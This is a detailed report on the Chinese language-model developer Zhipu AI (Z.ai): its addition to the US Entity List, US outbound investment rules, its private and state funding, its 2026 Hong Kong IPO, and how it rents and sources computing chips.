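# Zhipu AI's 2026 Hong Kong IPO and the financing of Chinese AI labs on the US Entity List

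## What is Zhipu AI, and what does the US Entity List stop it from doing?

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers from Tsinghua University, including computer scientists Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, founded it in 2019. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List of foreign parties. Suppliers need a licence to send these parties goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. On 8 January 2026 Zhipu became the first of China's major start-ups specialising in language models to go public, listing in Hong Kong. Larger Chinese technology groups that also develop such models, including Alibaba, were already listed.

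The Entity List governs what others may supply to a company on it. It does not stop that company from selling shares, even though newspapers often call it a blacklist, which could suggest that the company will struggle to raise money abroad. Other US rules cover investment, and they treat a private stake in Zhipu quite differently from a share bought on the stock exchange.

Zhipu's models are called GLM, for General Language Model. The company released GLM-130B in 2022, the chatbot model ChatGLM in 2023, GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-5.3, which has 743 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in August 2026. Anyone can download and run many of these models, but Zhipu earns its money from organisations, chiefly Chinese companies and public bodies that want a model on their own servers. These installations produced about 85% of its 2024 revenue of RMB312 million. By September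 2025 it had more than 12,000 institutional customers. Zhipu lost RMB2.96 billion in 2024, more than nine times its revenue, mostly because of research spending, so it depends on outside capital.

Zhipu AI's original legal name is Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd. It listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited, stock code 2513, according to the first-day trading announcement in HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*. It has used the brand Z.ai abroad since July 2025, and in July 2026 it changed its English company name to Z.AI Co., Ltd.

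The shares that trade in Hong Kong under that code are H shares, which are Hong Kong-traded shares of a company incorporated in mainland China. The same company may have other shares that do not trade anywhere. This affects any figure for Zhipu's worth, because market capitalisation is the share price times the number of all issued shares, including those that do not trade. For example, if a company has 400 million shares and 40 million of them trade at HK$100 each, its market capitalisation is HK$40 billion, but investors can buy and sell only HK$4 billion of it. State funds, which also matter for Zhipu's finances, are investment companies or funds that a Chinese central, provincial, city or district government owns or controls.

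### The rule of 16 January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, announced the decision on 15 January 2025. The rule took effect the next day, when it was published in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2025, vol. 90, p. 4617). It added ten Zhipu companies to the Entity List, six in Beijing and one each in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. They include Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, the parent company that went public a year later. Its later name changes make little difference, because the restriction applies to the company and the entry already lists "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology Co., Ltd." as aliases.

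For all ten companies, the licence requirement covers every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export rules. Those regulations cover American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, and some foreign products with American content or origins. Exporters therefore need a licence to send Zhipu even the many ordinary items that can normally go to China without one. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it will normally refuse them.

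The supplier must obtain any required export licence, and risks civil or criminal penalties if it doesn't. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), an exporter needs a licence even when the listed company is only the purchasing agent or freight forwarder. A supplier may also need one to give controlled technology or source code to a Zhipu employee visiting the United States.

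One error about the rule has circulated. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, a newsletter post that also reproduces the company's response in full, has Zhipu under a special "Footnote 4" designation, which would extend the licence requirement to more products made outside the United States with American technology. For an AI developer that would chiefly mean chips from foreign factories. But none of the ten Zhipu entries in the Federal Register carries the footnote. (Separate US controls on advanced chips apply to China as a whole, so its absence does not leave Zhipu free to buy them.)

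It is harder for a company to get off the list than to be added. The End-User Review Committee, with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury, adds a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove or amend an entry. Any one department can therefore keep Zhipu on the list. Zhipu may request removal in writing, with supporting documents, and the committee nominally has 30 days to consider the request. The restrictions stay in force until the government publishes the removal.

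The rule did not name every Zhipu company. Its ten entries all have addresses in mainland China, while Zhipu also works in Singapore, Malaysia, Britain and the Middle East. The restrictions cover an overseas branch because it is legally part of its parent. BIS does not automatically extend them to a separately incorporated subsidiary, but a subsidiary that buys on behalf of a listed company is likely breaking the law, as is anyone who knowingly supplies it.

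BIS tried to close this gap with a rule issued on 30 September 2025, which would extend the Entity List's limits to any company at least half owned by parties on the list. It suspended the rule for a year on 10 November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension with the trade truce between the two governments. If that is right, whether the list's limits reach Zhipu's subsidiaries that are not named on it depends a good deal on how trade talks go.

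### The government's reason and Zhipu's reply

The government's one-sentence reason for the listing was that the ten companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), the press release that accompanied the rule, adds nothing about Zhipu. Neither the rule nor the press release mentions a contract, customer, research project or military unit.

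This explanation is thin even compared with the rest of the rule. BIS added an eleventh Chinese company that day, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, for a specific activity, helping to develop lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon) for advanced chip factories in China. For Zhipu, it is unclear whether the committee meant a sale to the armed forces, joint research with a military institute, or published work that anyone, including the military, could use. The legal standard is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", so the committee should have had such facts, but it has no duty to publish them. The rule was also exempt from the usual public comment period.

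Zhipu answered on 15 January in a statement that Geopolitechs reproduced. The company strongly opposed the decision, which it said "lacks factual basis". It predicted no material effect on its business because it had its own core technology for building large models, and supported this with a history of its GLM series. Zhipu did not address the accusation that it helps the Chinese military, or mention military customers or military research even to deny having any. The public record from January 2025 therefore contains each side's assertion on this question but no supporting evidence.

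In late 2025, Zhipu told prospective investors that it had not relied on any item subject to US export rules between 2022 and mid-2025, and that its directors expected no material harm in the near future provided the US did not widen the restrictions. A company preparing an IPO is legally responsible for what it tells investors, so this deserves more weight than a press statement, though it is still Zhipu's own account. Its sales are consistent with that account. Revenue in the first half of 2025, roughly its first six months on the list, was RMB191 million, up from RMB45 million a year earlier. But most of those customers were in China, where an American export rule would probably put off few buyers. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) focused on damage to business confidence and to Zhipu's dealings with foreign partners, which growth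 in domestic revenue does not really test.

### May Americans buy Zhipu's shares?

The Entity List itself does not stop investors from buying Zhipu's shares. BIS tells American companies that they can deal with a listed party, and that the list imposes licence requirements only on exports, re-exports and transfers of items. An investor who buys a share does not send Zhipu any such item. Bank transfers are also lawful, unless the bank knows it is financing something that has been, or will be, exported illegally.

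BIS also says that it regards transactions "of any nature" with a listed company as a red flag, and recommends caution. A cautious compliance department at an American fund might therefore decide to avoid Zhipu, which would hurt the company even though the decision would be the fund's own.

The limits on investment come from a separate Treasury programme. In August 2023 President Biden ordered controls on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) put them into effect. The programme began on 2 January 2025, two weeks before Zhipu was added to the Entity List, and it also covers Hong Kong. Americans must notify the Treasury of some investments and are barred from making others, depending on what the Chinese company does. U.S. Treasury's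 *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that the department received about 100 notifications in roughly the first 21 months.

Here the Entity List does seem to affect investors, though indirectly. Section 850.224 of the regulation prohibits transactions involving companies that do any of the AI work it covers and are also on the Entity List. Zhipu's large models almost certainly count as such work. On that reading, an American venture fund could not buy a private stake in Zhipu after 16 January 2025, even if it notified the Treasury.

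The programme makes exceptions for publicly traded securities, index funds, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Another firm, McDermott, advises asset managers that the purchase must not give the buyer more than a minority shareholder's rights. An American pension fund can therefore own some of Zhipu's H shares, but it could not use a large purchase on the exchange to obtain, say, a board seat. It is less clear whether orders in the IPO itself are exempt, because the buyer commits to them before the shares trade.

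Going public therefore raised money for Zhipu and also changed its position under American law. While it was private, the outbound investment programme blocked most American investment in it. Since 8 January 2026, that programme has allowed the same investors to buy Zhipu's H shares from other holders in Hong Kong. These purchases don't give the company cash directly, but a wider pool of buyers tends to support the price at which it can sell new shares later.

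Congress has since given the programme a firmer legal basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which became law on 18 December 2025. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed regulations to carry out the act, which would restrict private deals considerably more than the current rules do. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes a prohibition on American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, and Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* calls the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for this administration. But the proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang's Associated Press report *US Treasury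 proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the 2024 regulations remain in force until the Treasury issues a final rule.

The Treasury could bar Americans from buying Zhipu's H shares by adding the company to a different list, the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List. It keeps this list under a 2020 presidential order that President Biden revised in 2021. Americans may not buy the publicly traded securities of companies on the list, so the exception that helps Zhipu under the outbound programme would not help here. The Treasury added the AI company SenseTime to the list in December 2021, days before its planned Hong Kong IPO.

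Being on the Entity List does not put a company on the Treasury's list, even if the accusations sound similar. The January 2025 rule amended only the export regulations. In late 2025, Zhipu summarised its position for prospective investors. It described the Entity List but mentioned no ban on Americans holding its securities, which it could hardly have left out if one had existed. This is decent evidence that there was no ban in late 2025, but weaker evidence for December 2026, since the Treasury can add a company at any time.

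## Who financed Zhipu up to the IPO, how much was state money, and what did the IPO raise?

Zhipu raised RMB8.36 billion in eight rounds before its IPO. State funds supplied about half of that money but owned only about a fifth of the shares, because most of them invested in the last round, at the highest price. The IPO raised about HK$5 billion, including the proceeds from extra shares that Zhipu issued in February 2026.

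Zhipu reported the RMB8.36 billion total to prospective investors in December 2025. Some press figures are much higher, including DIGITIMES's count of about 15 rounds and more than RMB16 billion. Zhipu's figure is more reliable, partly because the amounts for each round add up to it. Press counts may have treated instalments of one round as separate rounds, or included share sales between early investors, which brought Zhipu no cash, but neither clearly explains a gap of about RMB8 billion.

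### Technology companies and venture funds

The founders started Zhipu in 2019 with RMB10 million of capital and two outside backers, CAS Star and Huakong Technology Transfer, which together held about 23%. The table shows the later funding rounds. Its first row combines two small rounds, one of which the investor paid for with intellectual property instead of cash. The first two rows give the date of agreement, and the others give the date of completion.

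| Date | Raised (RMB million) | Value of Zhipu afterwards (RMB billion) | Largest investors (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 172 | 0.9 | Tongzhi Investments (47), a Fortune Capital fund (37) |
| Early 2022 | 208 | 2.1 | Legend Capital (125), Qiming Venture Partners (83) |
| July–August 2023 | 410 | 3.2 | Meituan (300) |
| November 2023–January 2024 | 609 | 4.6 | Capital Today (255), Ant Group (150) |
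| August 2024 | 1,229 | 7.2 | Tencent (200), Beijing Shunying (150) |
| November 2024 | 1,359 | 13.4 | Ant Group (400), Prosperity7 (213), Beijing city (200) |
| December 2024–May 2025 | 4,377 | 24.4 | Wuqing district in Tianjin (950); Haidian district, Zhuhai city and Pudong district (500 each) |

Venture firms were Zhipu's main investors until 2023, when the food delivery company Meituan provided most of the money in one round. Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, eventually invested RMB600 million, the most of any technology company. Tencent invested RMB200 million in a round that Zhipu completed in August 2024, though press accounts often list it among the 2023 investors.

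Some well-known backers are hard to find in Zhipu's shareholder table because they invested through other companies. Xiaomi's link appears to be Beijing Shunying, a partnership whose managing company belongs to Xiaomi's founder Lei Jun and three other people. Alibaba's is probably Hangzhou Duoxiang, a 1.68% shareholder controlled by four people with senior careers at Alibaba. Duoxiang bought about three-quarters of its shares from Ant, so it paid only RMB50 million to Zhipu itself. HongShan, the venture firm formerly called Sequoia China, does not appear under its own name.

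Prosperity7, which belongs to the venture arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, paid RMB213 million in November 2024 for a stake that stood at 1.23% before the IPO. The totals for state funds below exclude this investment because they cover only money from Chinese governments.

### The state funds

City government funds began investing in Zhipu before the US put it on the Entity List. Shen reported in *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing, Shenzhen government funds as shareholders* that funds under the two cities' governments bought stakes in November 2024. Beijing's AI industry fund paid RMB200 million. The Shenzhen investor was probably Zhaoshang Shuke, which paid RMB60 million and was the only buyer in that round with Shenzhen in its name.

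In December 2024, three district governments invested far more. A fund mostly owned by Tianjin's Wuqing district invested RMB950 million, the largest state investment in Zhipu, and funds of Beijing's Haidian and Daxing districts invested RMB500 million and RMB300 million. These investments came weeks before the Entity List rule of 16 January 2025.

State-backed funds kept investing after the Entity List rule took effect. Ten days later, on 26 January, a Zhuhai city fund agreed to lend Zhipu RMB100 million that would convert into shares, and in March it agreed to lend RMB400 million more. Funds from Hangzhou, Chengdu, Beijing and Shanghai's Pudong district also bought shares in the round that Zhipu completed in May. Reuters counted three state-backed investments within weeks.

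City and district funds put in RMB1.75 billion in December 2024 alone, before the rule, and about RMB1.95 billion in the months after it. Because they were already buying heavily, it is hard to argue that they stepped in mainly to rescue a company that America had shut out.

| Government behind the fund | Paid to Zhipu (RMB million) | Stake before the IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Wuqing district, Tianjin | 950 | 3.90% |
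| Haidian district, Beijing | 500 | 2.05% |
| Zhuhai city | 500 | 2.05% |
| Pudong district, Shanghai | 500 | 2.05% |
| Beijing city | 400 | 1.98% |
| Hangzhou city | 350 | 1.44% |
| Daxing district, Beijing | 300 | 1.23% |
| Chengdu High-tech Zone | 300 | 1.23% |
| Shangcheng district, Hangzhou | 100 | 0.41% |
| National Social Security Fund | 229 | 1.66% |
| Xiamen city | 50 | 0.44% |
| Hunan province | 106 | 2.04% |
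| Total | 4,285 | 20.5% |

The last three governments are less obvious cases of state investment. China's national pension reserve supplied 98% of the money in one fund and Xiamen supplied 70% of another, but a private firm, Legend Capital, manages both. Fortune Capital, which the province of Hunan controls, manages the third fund, but nearly all of that fund's money comes from 49 other investors. Without Hunan, the state total is 18.4%. The nine city and district funds at the top of the table held 16.3%.

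The count excludes funds in which a government holds a minority interest, such as a Qiming fund in which the city of Kunshan holds 30%. It also excludes Zhaoshang Shuke and a telecoms fund from Hubei, which together held under 0.8% and whose ultimate owners are less clear. A broader count might reach 21% or 22%.

The nine city and district funds supplied about 85% of the last private round. They paid RMB60.52 a share, adjusted for a later share split, while Meituan had paid RMB17.42 in 2023. The funds may have paid a little too much, since several earlier investors sold shares privately in August 2025 for roughly RMB47 to RMB50 each, although those older shares may have carried weaker rights. The IPO price was equivalent to about RMB105 a share, so the state funds still had a large paper gain by January 2026.

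### What the governments wanted in return

Local governments in China often invest to attract companies and tax revenue as well as to earn a return, and some of Zhipu's backers had local aims. Chengdu wanted Sichuan province's first major AI model, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025), and Zhuhai's money was for developing the GLM models. Zhipu has subsidiaries named after Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu, Shanghai and Tianjin.

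At least some state investors likely expected their money to go into a local business. The strongest evidence is the Tianjin subsidiary, which Zhipu set up in October 2024 with registered capital of RMB950 million, the same amount the Wuqing-backed fund invested two months later. Another major subsidiary, Beijing Knowledge Xingyao, dates from September 2024 and has registered capital of RMB300 million, the same as Daxing's investment. These matches don't prove there was an agreement, because registered capital is an amount that shareholders commit to a company and may not yet have paid.

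In early July 2025 two Shanghai state-backed firms, Pudong Venture Capital Group and Zhangjiang Group, announced an RMB1 billion investment in Zhipu. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms* reported that Zhipu and its partners would also build AI infrastructure in the city, and that only the first instalment had arrived. The December shareholder table shows RMB500 million from a Pudong fund in which Zhangjiang has a 20% interest, and no sign of a second instalment. Shanghai seems to have paid only half of the announced sum by the IPO.

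It is less clear whether any city also promised to buy Zhipu's products. Public bodies are among its main customers, so a government could easily be both shareholder and client, but the investment terms Zhipu disclosed do not link any contract to a stake.

### Did the state control Zhipu?

The state's shares do not give it control of Zhipu. The founders and the employee shareholding vehicles, which act together under a formal agreement, held 33.03% before the IPO and about 30% after it. Chairman Liu Debing controls the employee vehicles and the founders' main holding company. The state funds answer to a dozen governments, none of which had more than about 5%, even counting the city of Beijing and its two districts as one.

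Until Zhipu listed, the private investors had some special rights, including the right to nominate directors and, more importantly, the right to make Zhipu buy back their shares. Zhipu suspended the buyback right before applying to list on 30 June 2025, but it would have returned if the listing had not happened within 12 months. Zhipu had to account for its buyback obligations as debt, which added RMB469 million to its 2024 loss. These obligations gave it a strong reason to list quickly, whatever the state of the market.

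In June 2025 OpenAI, an American competitor, drew attention to Zhipu's state backing. The filings show that about half the money Zhipu had raised came from state funds, but they do not support calling it a state-owned company. Local officials can also influence a company as customers, regulators or suppliers of land and computing power, and a shareholder table reveals little about that influence.

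### How the IPO worked

Zhipu applied to list under Chapter 18C, Hong Kong's rules for specialist technology companies that cannot meet the ordinary listing tests. It had no profits, and its revenue was too small for the ordinary tests open to loss-making companies.

One condition is that experienced independent investors must already have backed the company. Zhipu relied on two that had invested at least a year before its application, each with more than 3% of the shares and together with more than 10%. Meituan had 4.27% and Legend Capital's funds had 6.73%. Legend's figure included 1.66% from the national pension fund and 0.44% from the fund mostly owned by Xiamen, so part of the independent investment Zhipu used to meet the condition was state money under private management.

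The offer ran from 30 December 2025 to 5 January 2026. Zhipu offered 37,419,500 new shares at a fixed price of HK$116.20, whereas many IPOs give a price range and set the final price after seeing demand. Zhipu initially reserved 1,871,000 of the shares, or 5%, for retail investors in Hong Kong and the rest for investors elsewhere, mainly institutions.

Eleven cornerstone investors agreed to buy about 25.7 million Zhipu shares, or 69% of the offer, for just under HK$3 billion before the public could apply. Cornerstone investors get a fixed allocation in return for promising not to sell for a set period.

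Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Hong Kong IPO With HK$3 Billion in Cornerstone Commitments* named JSC International Investment Fund, Taikang Life Insurance, GF Fund Management and a Hillhouse fund among the cornerstone investors. How much of their money came from the state is difficult to tell from the names, because a pooled fund can invest for many clients. The state funds' stake fell from 20.5% to 18.7% when Zhipu issued the new shares, and all 11 cornerstone investors together received 5.8% of the company. The state would therefore have held at most about 25%, even if every cornerstone investor had been a state investor.

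Hong Kong retail investors applied for about 2.2 billion shares, which was 1,159 times the number first reserved for them and five times the company's total. The multiple was so high partly because the retail portion was worth only HK$217 million and people applying through brokers paid in advance only what their broker required. The demand triggered a transfer of shares from the international portion to retail buyers, which changed who received the shares but not how much Zhipu raised.

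Zhipu avoided any doubt about the US outbound investment rules by selling its IPO shares only to buyers who were not "United States persons" as those rules define them, according to its February filing under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. US restrictions therefore narrowed the pool of buyers, but with this much demand they probably did not cost Zhipu much.

### What the IPO raised

Zhipu sold 37,419,500 new shares at HK$116.20 each, raising HK$4.35 billion, or about HK$4.17 billion after fees and expenses. It planned to spend about 70% of the net amount on model research. The new shares made up 8.5% of the company's 440,230,190 shares after the sale, so the offer price valued Zhipu at HK$51.2 billion. *Knowledge Atlas Technology global offering and HK listing* (2026), by the underwriters' law firm, Baker McKenzie, gives the same figures in round numbers.

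That valuation was based on trading in very few shares. Only 11.7 million, or 2.7% of the company, were free to trade on the first day, so a modest amount of buying or selling could move the price a long way. Just over half of Zhipu's shares remained unlisted. Chinese law barred existing shareholders from selling their H shares for 12 months, and the cornerstone investors had separately agreed not to sell.

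Zhipu's shares began trading on 8 January. The Hong Kong arm of China International Capital Corporation (CICC), the bank responsible for supporting the price, bought 722,600 shares that day at HK$116.10 to HK$116.20, so the price must have touched or slipped just below the offer price. It then recovered, and reports put the first-day close at either HK$131.50 or HK$130.60. No exchange record cited here settles which is right, but both prices are 12% to 13% above the offer price and value the company at between HK$57 billion and HK$58 billion.

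The underwriters also had an over-allotment option, the right to have extra shares issued at the offer price shortly after the IPO. They had sold 5,612,900 more shares than the basic offer contained, and some buyers had agreed to wait for delivery. If the price had fallen, the underwriters could have bought those shares on the market below the offer price, which would have helped support the share price. The price rose, so they used the option instead. Knowledge Atlas Technology confirmed that they exercised it in full on 4 February 2026.

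This brought Zhipu another HK$652 million, or HK$633 million after costs. In total, the IPO raised HK$5.0 billion before costs and about HK$4.8 billion after. Zhipu issued 43,032,400 shares for this money, or 9.65% of the enlarged company. The gross total was about RMB4.5 billion, only slightly more than Zhipu had raised in its last private round, where most of the money came from city and district governments.

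## How much computing power was the money meant to buy, and could Zhipu get it?

The IPO raised enough to fund about 16 months of research at Zhipu's early-2025 rate of spending, and most of the research money probably goes to computing. Zhipu rents most of its computing power and ran short of it within weeks of listing, but by August 2026 it reported serving customers from more than 100,000 Chinese chips. It has disclosed much less about the chips that train its main models.

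### Why Zhipu needed cash

Zhipu's revenue more than doubled every year from 2022 to 2025, but in every period it spent more on research than it took in as revenue. The table gives its results in millions of yuan. The adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay, listing costs and the accounting effect of the early investors' buyback rights.

| Period | Revenue | Research spending | Net loss | Adjusted loss |
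|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.4 | 84.4 | 143.7 | 97.4 |
| 2023 | 124.5 | 528.9 | 788.0 | 621.0 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,195.4 | 2,958.0 | 2,465.6 |
| First half of 2025 | 190.9 | 1,594.7 | 2,357.9 | 1,752.0 |
| All of 2025 | 724.3 | 3,180.4 | 4,718.2 | 3,182.0 |
| First half of 2026 | 953.9 | 2,131.2 | 2,072.0 | 1,964.1 |

The 2025 totals come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, and the latest figures come from Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. In the first half of 2026, the adjusted loss rose 12%, while the net loss fell 12%, mainly because the buyback rights ended when Zhipu listed.

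Zhipu was not about to run out of money when it went public. At the end of October 2025, it had RMB8.9 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit, enough for more than two years at the rate it was using up cash in early 2025. Much of that was credit, though, and its cash at the end of 2025 was RMB2.3 billion, enough for about seven months at that rate.

A shift in Zhipu's business also increased its need for computing power. In the first half of 2025, 85% of revenue came from customers who installed its models on their own servers. A year later, 86.5% came from customers who used the models over the internet, on computers that Zhipu had to provide. Revenue from these cloud customers rose from RMB29 million to RMB825 million. The cost of serving all customers rose from RMB95 million to RMB702 million, an increase Zhipu attributed mainly to computing fees.

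### Renting the machines

Zhipu does not separate computing from other research costs in its results announcements, but its staff costs allow a rough estimate. It spent RMB500 million on all its employees in the first half of 2025. Even if all of them worked in research, at least 69% of the research budget went on something other than pay. In the first half of 2026 that minimum rose to 77%. Most of this was probably spent on computing, although it would also include other costs such as preparing data.

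Zhipu reported that each yuan it spent on computing, for training and for serving customers, brought in about 14 times as much cloud revenue in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Cloud revenue grew about 28-fold, so computing spending must have roughly doubled, probably to around RMB2 billion for the half-year. At that rate, the IPO money would buy about a year of computing.

Zhipu buys this computing power from outside companies, and it warns investors that a disruption to their services or a change in their prices could hurt it. It does not seem to depend heavily on any one of them, since its largest supplier of any kind accounted for 13% of purchases in the first half of 2025, down from 33% in 2022.

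In 2024 Zhipu mostly leased computing equipment, which counted as capital expenditure. In 2025 it switched to buying computing mainly as a service, with some leasing, and its capital expenditure fell from RMB462 million to RMB75 million. Its electricity use also suggests that the computers it used were not on its own premises. According to its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), Zhipu and all its subsidiaries bought 1.12 million kilowatt-hours in 2025, as much as a one-gigawatt data centre would use in a little over an hour.

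### The plans for the money

Zhipu set aside 70% of the IPO's net proceeds for model research, or HK$2.92 billion before counting the extra shares it issued in February. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the research money was for 2026 to 2028. Zhipu split the rest equally among the platform through which customers use its models, partnerships and investments, and working capital, at about HK$417 million each. If it divides the research money between pay and other costs as it did in early 2025, roughly HK$2 billion would go to other costs, mainly computing.

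The IPO could have paid for only part of the plan. The net proceeds, including the extra shares, were about RMB4.3 billion. Zhipu spent RMB266 million a month on research in the first half of 2025. At that rate, the whole sum would have lasted about 16 months, and the 70% meant for research about 11. Spread over three years, the research money comes to RMB84 million a month, less than a third of what Zhipu was already spending.

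Zhipu has since raised far more, and its stated plans for the money have shifted somewhat towards computing. In July 2026 it completed a HK$31.4 billion placing, a quick sale of new shares to selected investors. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026) describes the placing as a response to the computing bottleneck. The money would pay for more than six years of research at the early-2026 rate of spending, so Zhipu must expect that spending to rise steeply.

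In September Zhipu announced another placing and an issue of convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares. Together they were worth about US$5 billion. Zhipu assigned 60% of the money, about US$3 billion, to next-generation models and a "self-training" system. That amount is nearly five times what the whole IPO raised. The plans also include computing infrastructure. The self-training system uses existing GLM models to write and check training data and build practice tasks for their successors. Running the older models to produce this material also takes computing power.

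The plan for a further listing in Shanghai, announced in June, is less specific. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the RMB15 billion would go mainly to developing models. RTHK's *Z.ai to use listing cash on AGI push as US gulf closes* (2026) gives the aim as artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work.

It is unclear whether Zhipu now intends to own more of its machines. On 31 August 2026, it reported no specific plans to acquire major capital assets. Two weeks later, it was raising money partly to build computing infrastructure, but it could still spend that money on long contracts with companies that own the hardware.

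### What the Entity List changes for a company that rents

Before the IPO, Zhipu's sanctions lawyers accepted the company's view that being on the Entity List had not materially harmed it. They based their advice on the company's claim that it had not relied on any item covered by US export rules.

Zhipu's claim could be true even if some of its suppliers used American chips, which have dominated the training of large models. The restrictions apply to what suppliers send to Zhipu, and a company that rents time on a computer does not normally receive the chips inside it. The claim therefore doesn't establish whether Zhipu used American hardware.

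### The shortage of February 2026

Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026, about a month after listing. Demand rose so quickly that it almost exhausted the company's computing reserves, Yicai Global reported, and Zhipu temporarily suspended sales of its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers. Its shares fell 23% during the episode. Zhipu had raised HK$5 billion only weeks before, so its immediate problem was getting enough computing power.

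Zhipu responded partly by charging more. In February it raised Coding Plan prices by 30% and ended the discount for new customers. By March, it was charging developers 83% more for access to its models than at the end of 2025. The company presented this as proof that customers valued its technology, but also described a "computing power panic". Both explanations may be partly right, but Zhipu was also turning subscribers away, and did not open the Coding Plan to all users until August. It would have had less reason to do this if it had spare computing power.

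Zhipu's rival MiniMax also raised prices because of strong demand and limited computing capacity, according to Caixin Global. This suggests that the shortage came more from industry-wide causes, including the US controls on advanced chips for all of China, than from Zhipu's place on the Entity List.

Zhipu's accounts suggest that money did help it get computing power. Between December 2025 and June 2026, its advance payments for computing and other services rose from RMB116 million to RMB1.24 billion, and its unpaid computing bills nearly doubled to RMB1.43 billion. Suppliers were evidently willing to sell to Zhipu on a large scale, and some let it pay later.

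On 16 September 2026, Zhipu's managers told investors that computing supply was no longer a major constraint on short-term growth. They raised their forecast of annual recurring revenue at the end of 2026 from US$2.4 billion to US$3 billion. This measure estimates a year's income from current subscriptions, so it differs from revenue for 2026. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends*, also credits the new financing with easing the shortage.

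The September money cannot have provided the extra capacity by itself, because Zhipu completed that placing on the same day as the forecast, too late to have turned the cash into working machines. Either the capacity came from earlier spending, or the managers were counting computing power they expected to receive. Zhipu has also signed agreements to share revenue with cloud companies that offer its models on their own platforms, which reduces how much computing power it has to supply itself.

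The forecast is also far from Zhipu's results to date. The company's revenue for the entire first half of 2026 was about US$142 million.

### Chips for serving customers

A developer needs chips for training and inference. Training creates a model and usually requires thousands of chips to work closely together for weeks. Inference is running the finished model to answer customers' requests. Smaller groups of chips can handle separate requests, so inference is usually easier than training to move to a new supplier's hardware.

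Zhipu has adapted its GLM models to run on chips from three Chinese suppliers, Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads. For GLM-5, it rewrote some of the low-level software to reduce the time chips spend waiting for data. It then claimed that Chinese chips could run its models about as efficiently as the best foreign chips.

Zhipu was more candid about the difficulties in August 2026, when it reported that the main problem with Chinese chips was their limited memory and how slowly they moved data in and out of it. This made very long inputs especially hard to handle. Its engineers redesigned the system to do more calculation so that it moved less data, which tripled performance on the same hardware. By then Zhipu claimed only that, for coding work, the chips were comparable to mainstream imported ones in value for money.

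GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model released that month, was the first that Zhipu served to very large numbers of users entirely from a cluster of Chinese chips. This suggests that Zhipu had previously used at least some foreign chips for its busiest services.

Zhipu put the cluster at more than 100,000 chips. Earlier in August, TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported that the company was adding more than 50,000. The two figures are compatible, but neither is an independent count. The accounting firm KPMG reviewed Zhipu's half-year financial information, which supports the growth in cloud sales, and a business of that size needs a lot of chips, regardless of who made them.

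There is more reason to doubt Zhipu's claim that its inference cost per token (the small unit of text a model processes) fell by 80% in 2026. Zhipu was raising prices at the same time, so an 80% saving across the whole service should have produced a very large profit margin, but the cloud business's gross margin was 24.6% in the first half, up from 18.9% for all of 2025. Perhaps most of the saving came after June, or it applied only to some models.

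Zhipu may also have a much larger source of Chinese chips. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reported in July that the company had finished a data centre of about one gigawatt. Chang's *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (2026) reported that the company's shares rose 37% amid such reports. ServerNews' *Z.AI построила гигантский ИИ ЦОД исключительно на китайских ускорителях* (2026) adds that only part of the centre was operating. It traces the story to Bloomberg, so the coverage may all rest on one original report.

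The centre's size is hard to reconcile with Zhipu's other figures unless most of it was still empty. If 100,000 chips used a gigawatt in total, each would need ten kilowatts, far more than an AI chip draws even with its cooling and networking.

Zhipu probably does not own most of it either. At the end of June, all its property and equipment was worth RMB855 million, and the company had no outstanding commitments to buy more. A gigawatt of AI chips would cost many times that amount. The most likely explanation is that another company paid for the building and its chips, and Zhipu rents the capacity.

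### Chips for training

There is less evidence that Zhipu can train its best models without American chips. In January 2026 it announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei chips. That shows the hardware can train a working model, but GLM-Image is far smaller than Zhipu's main language models.

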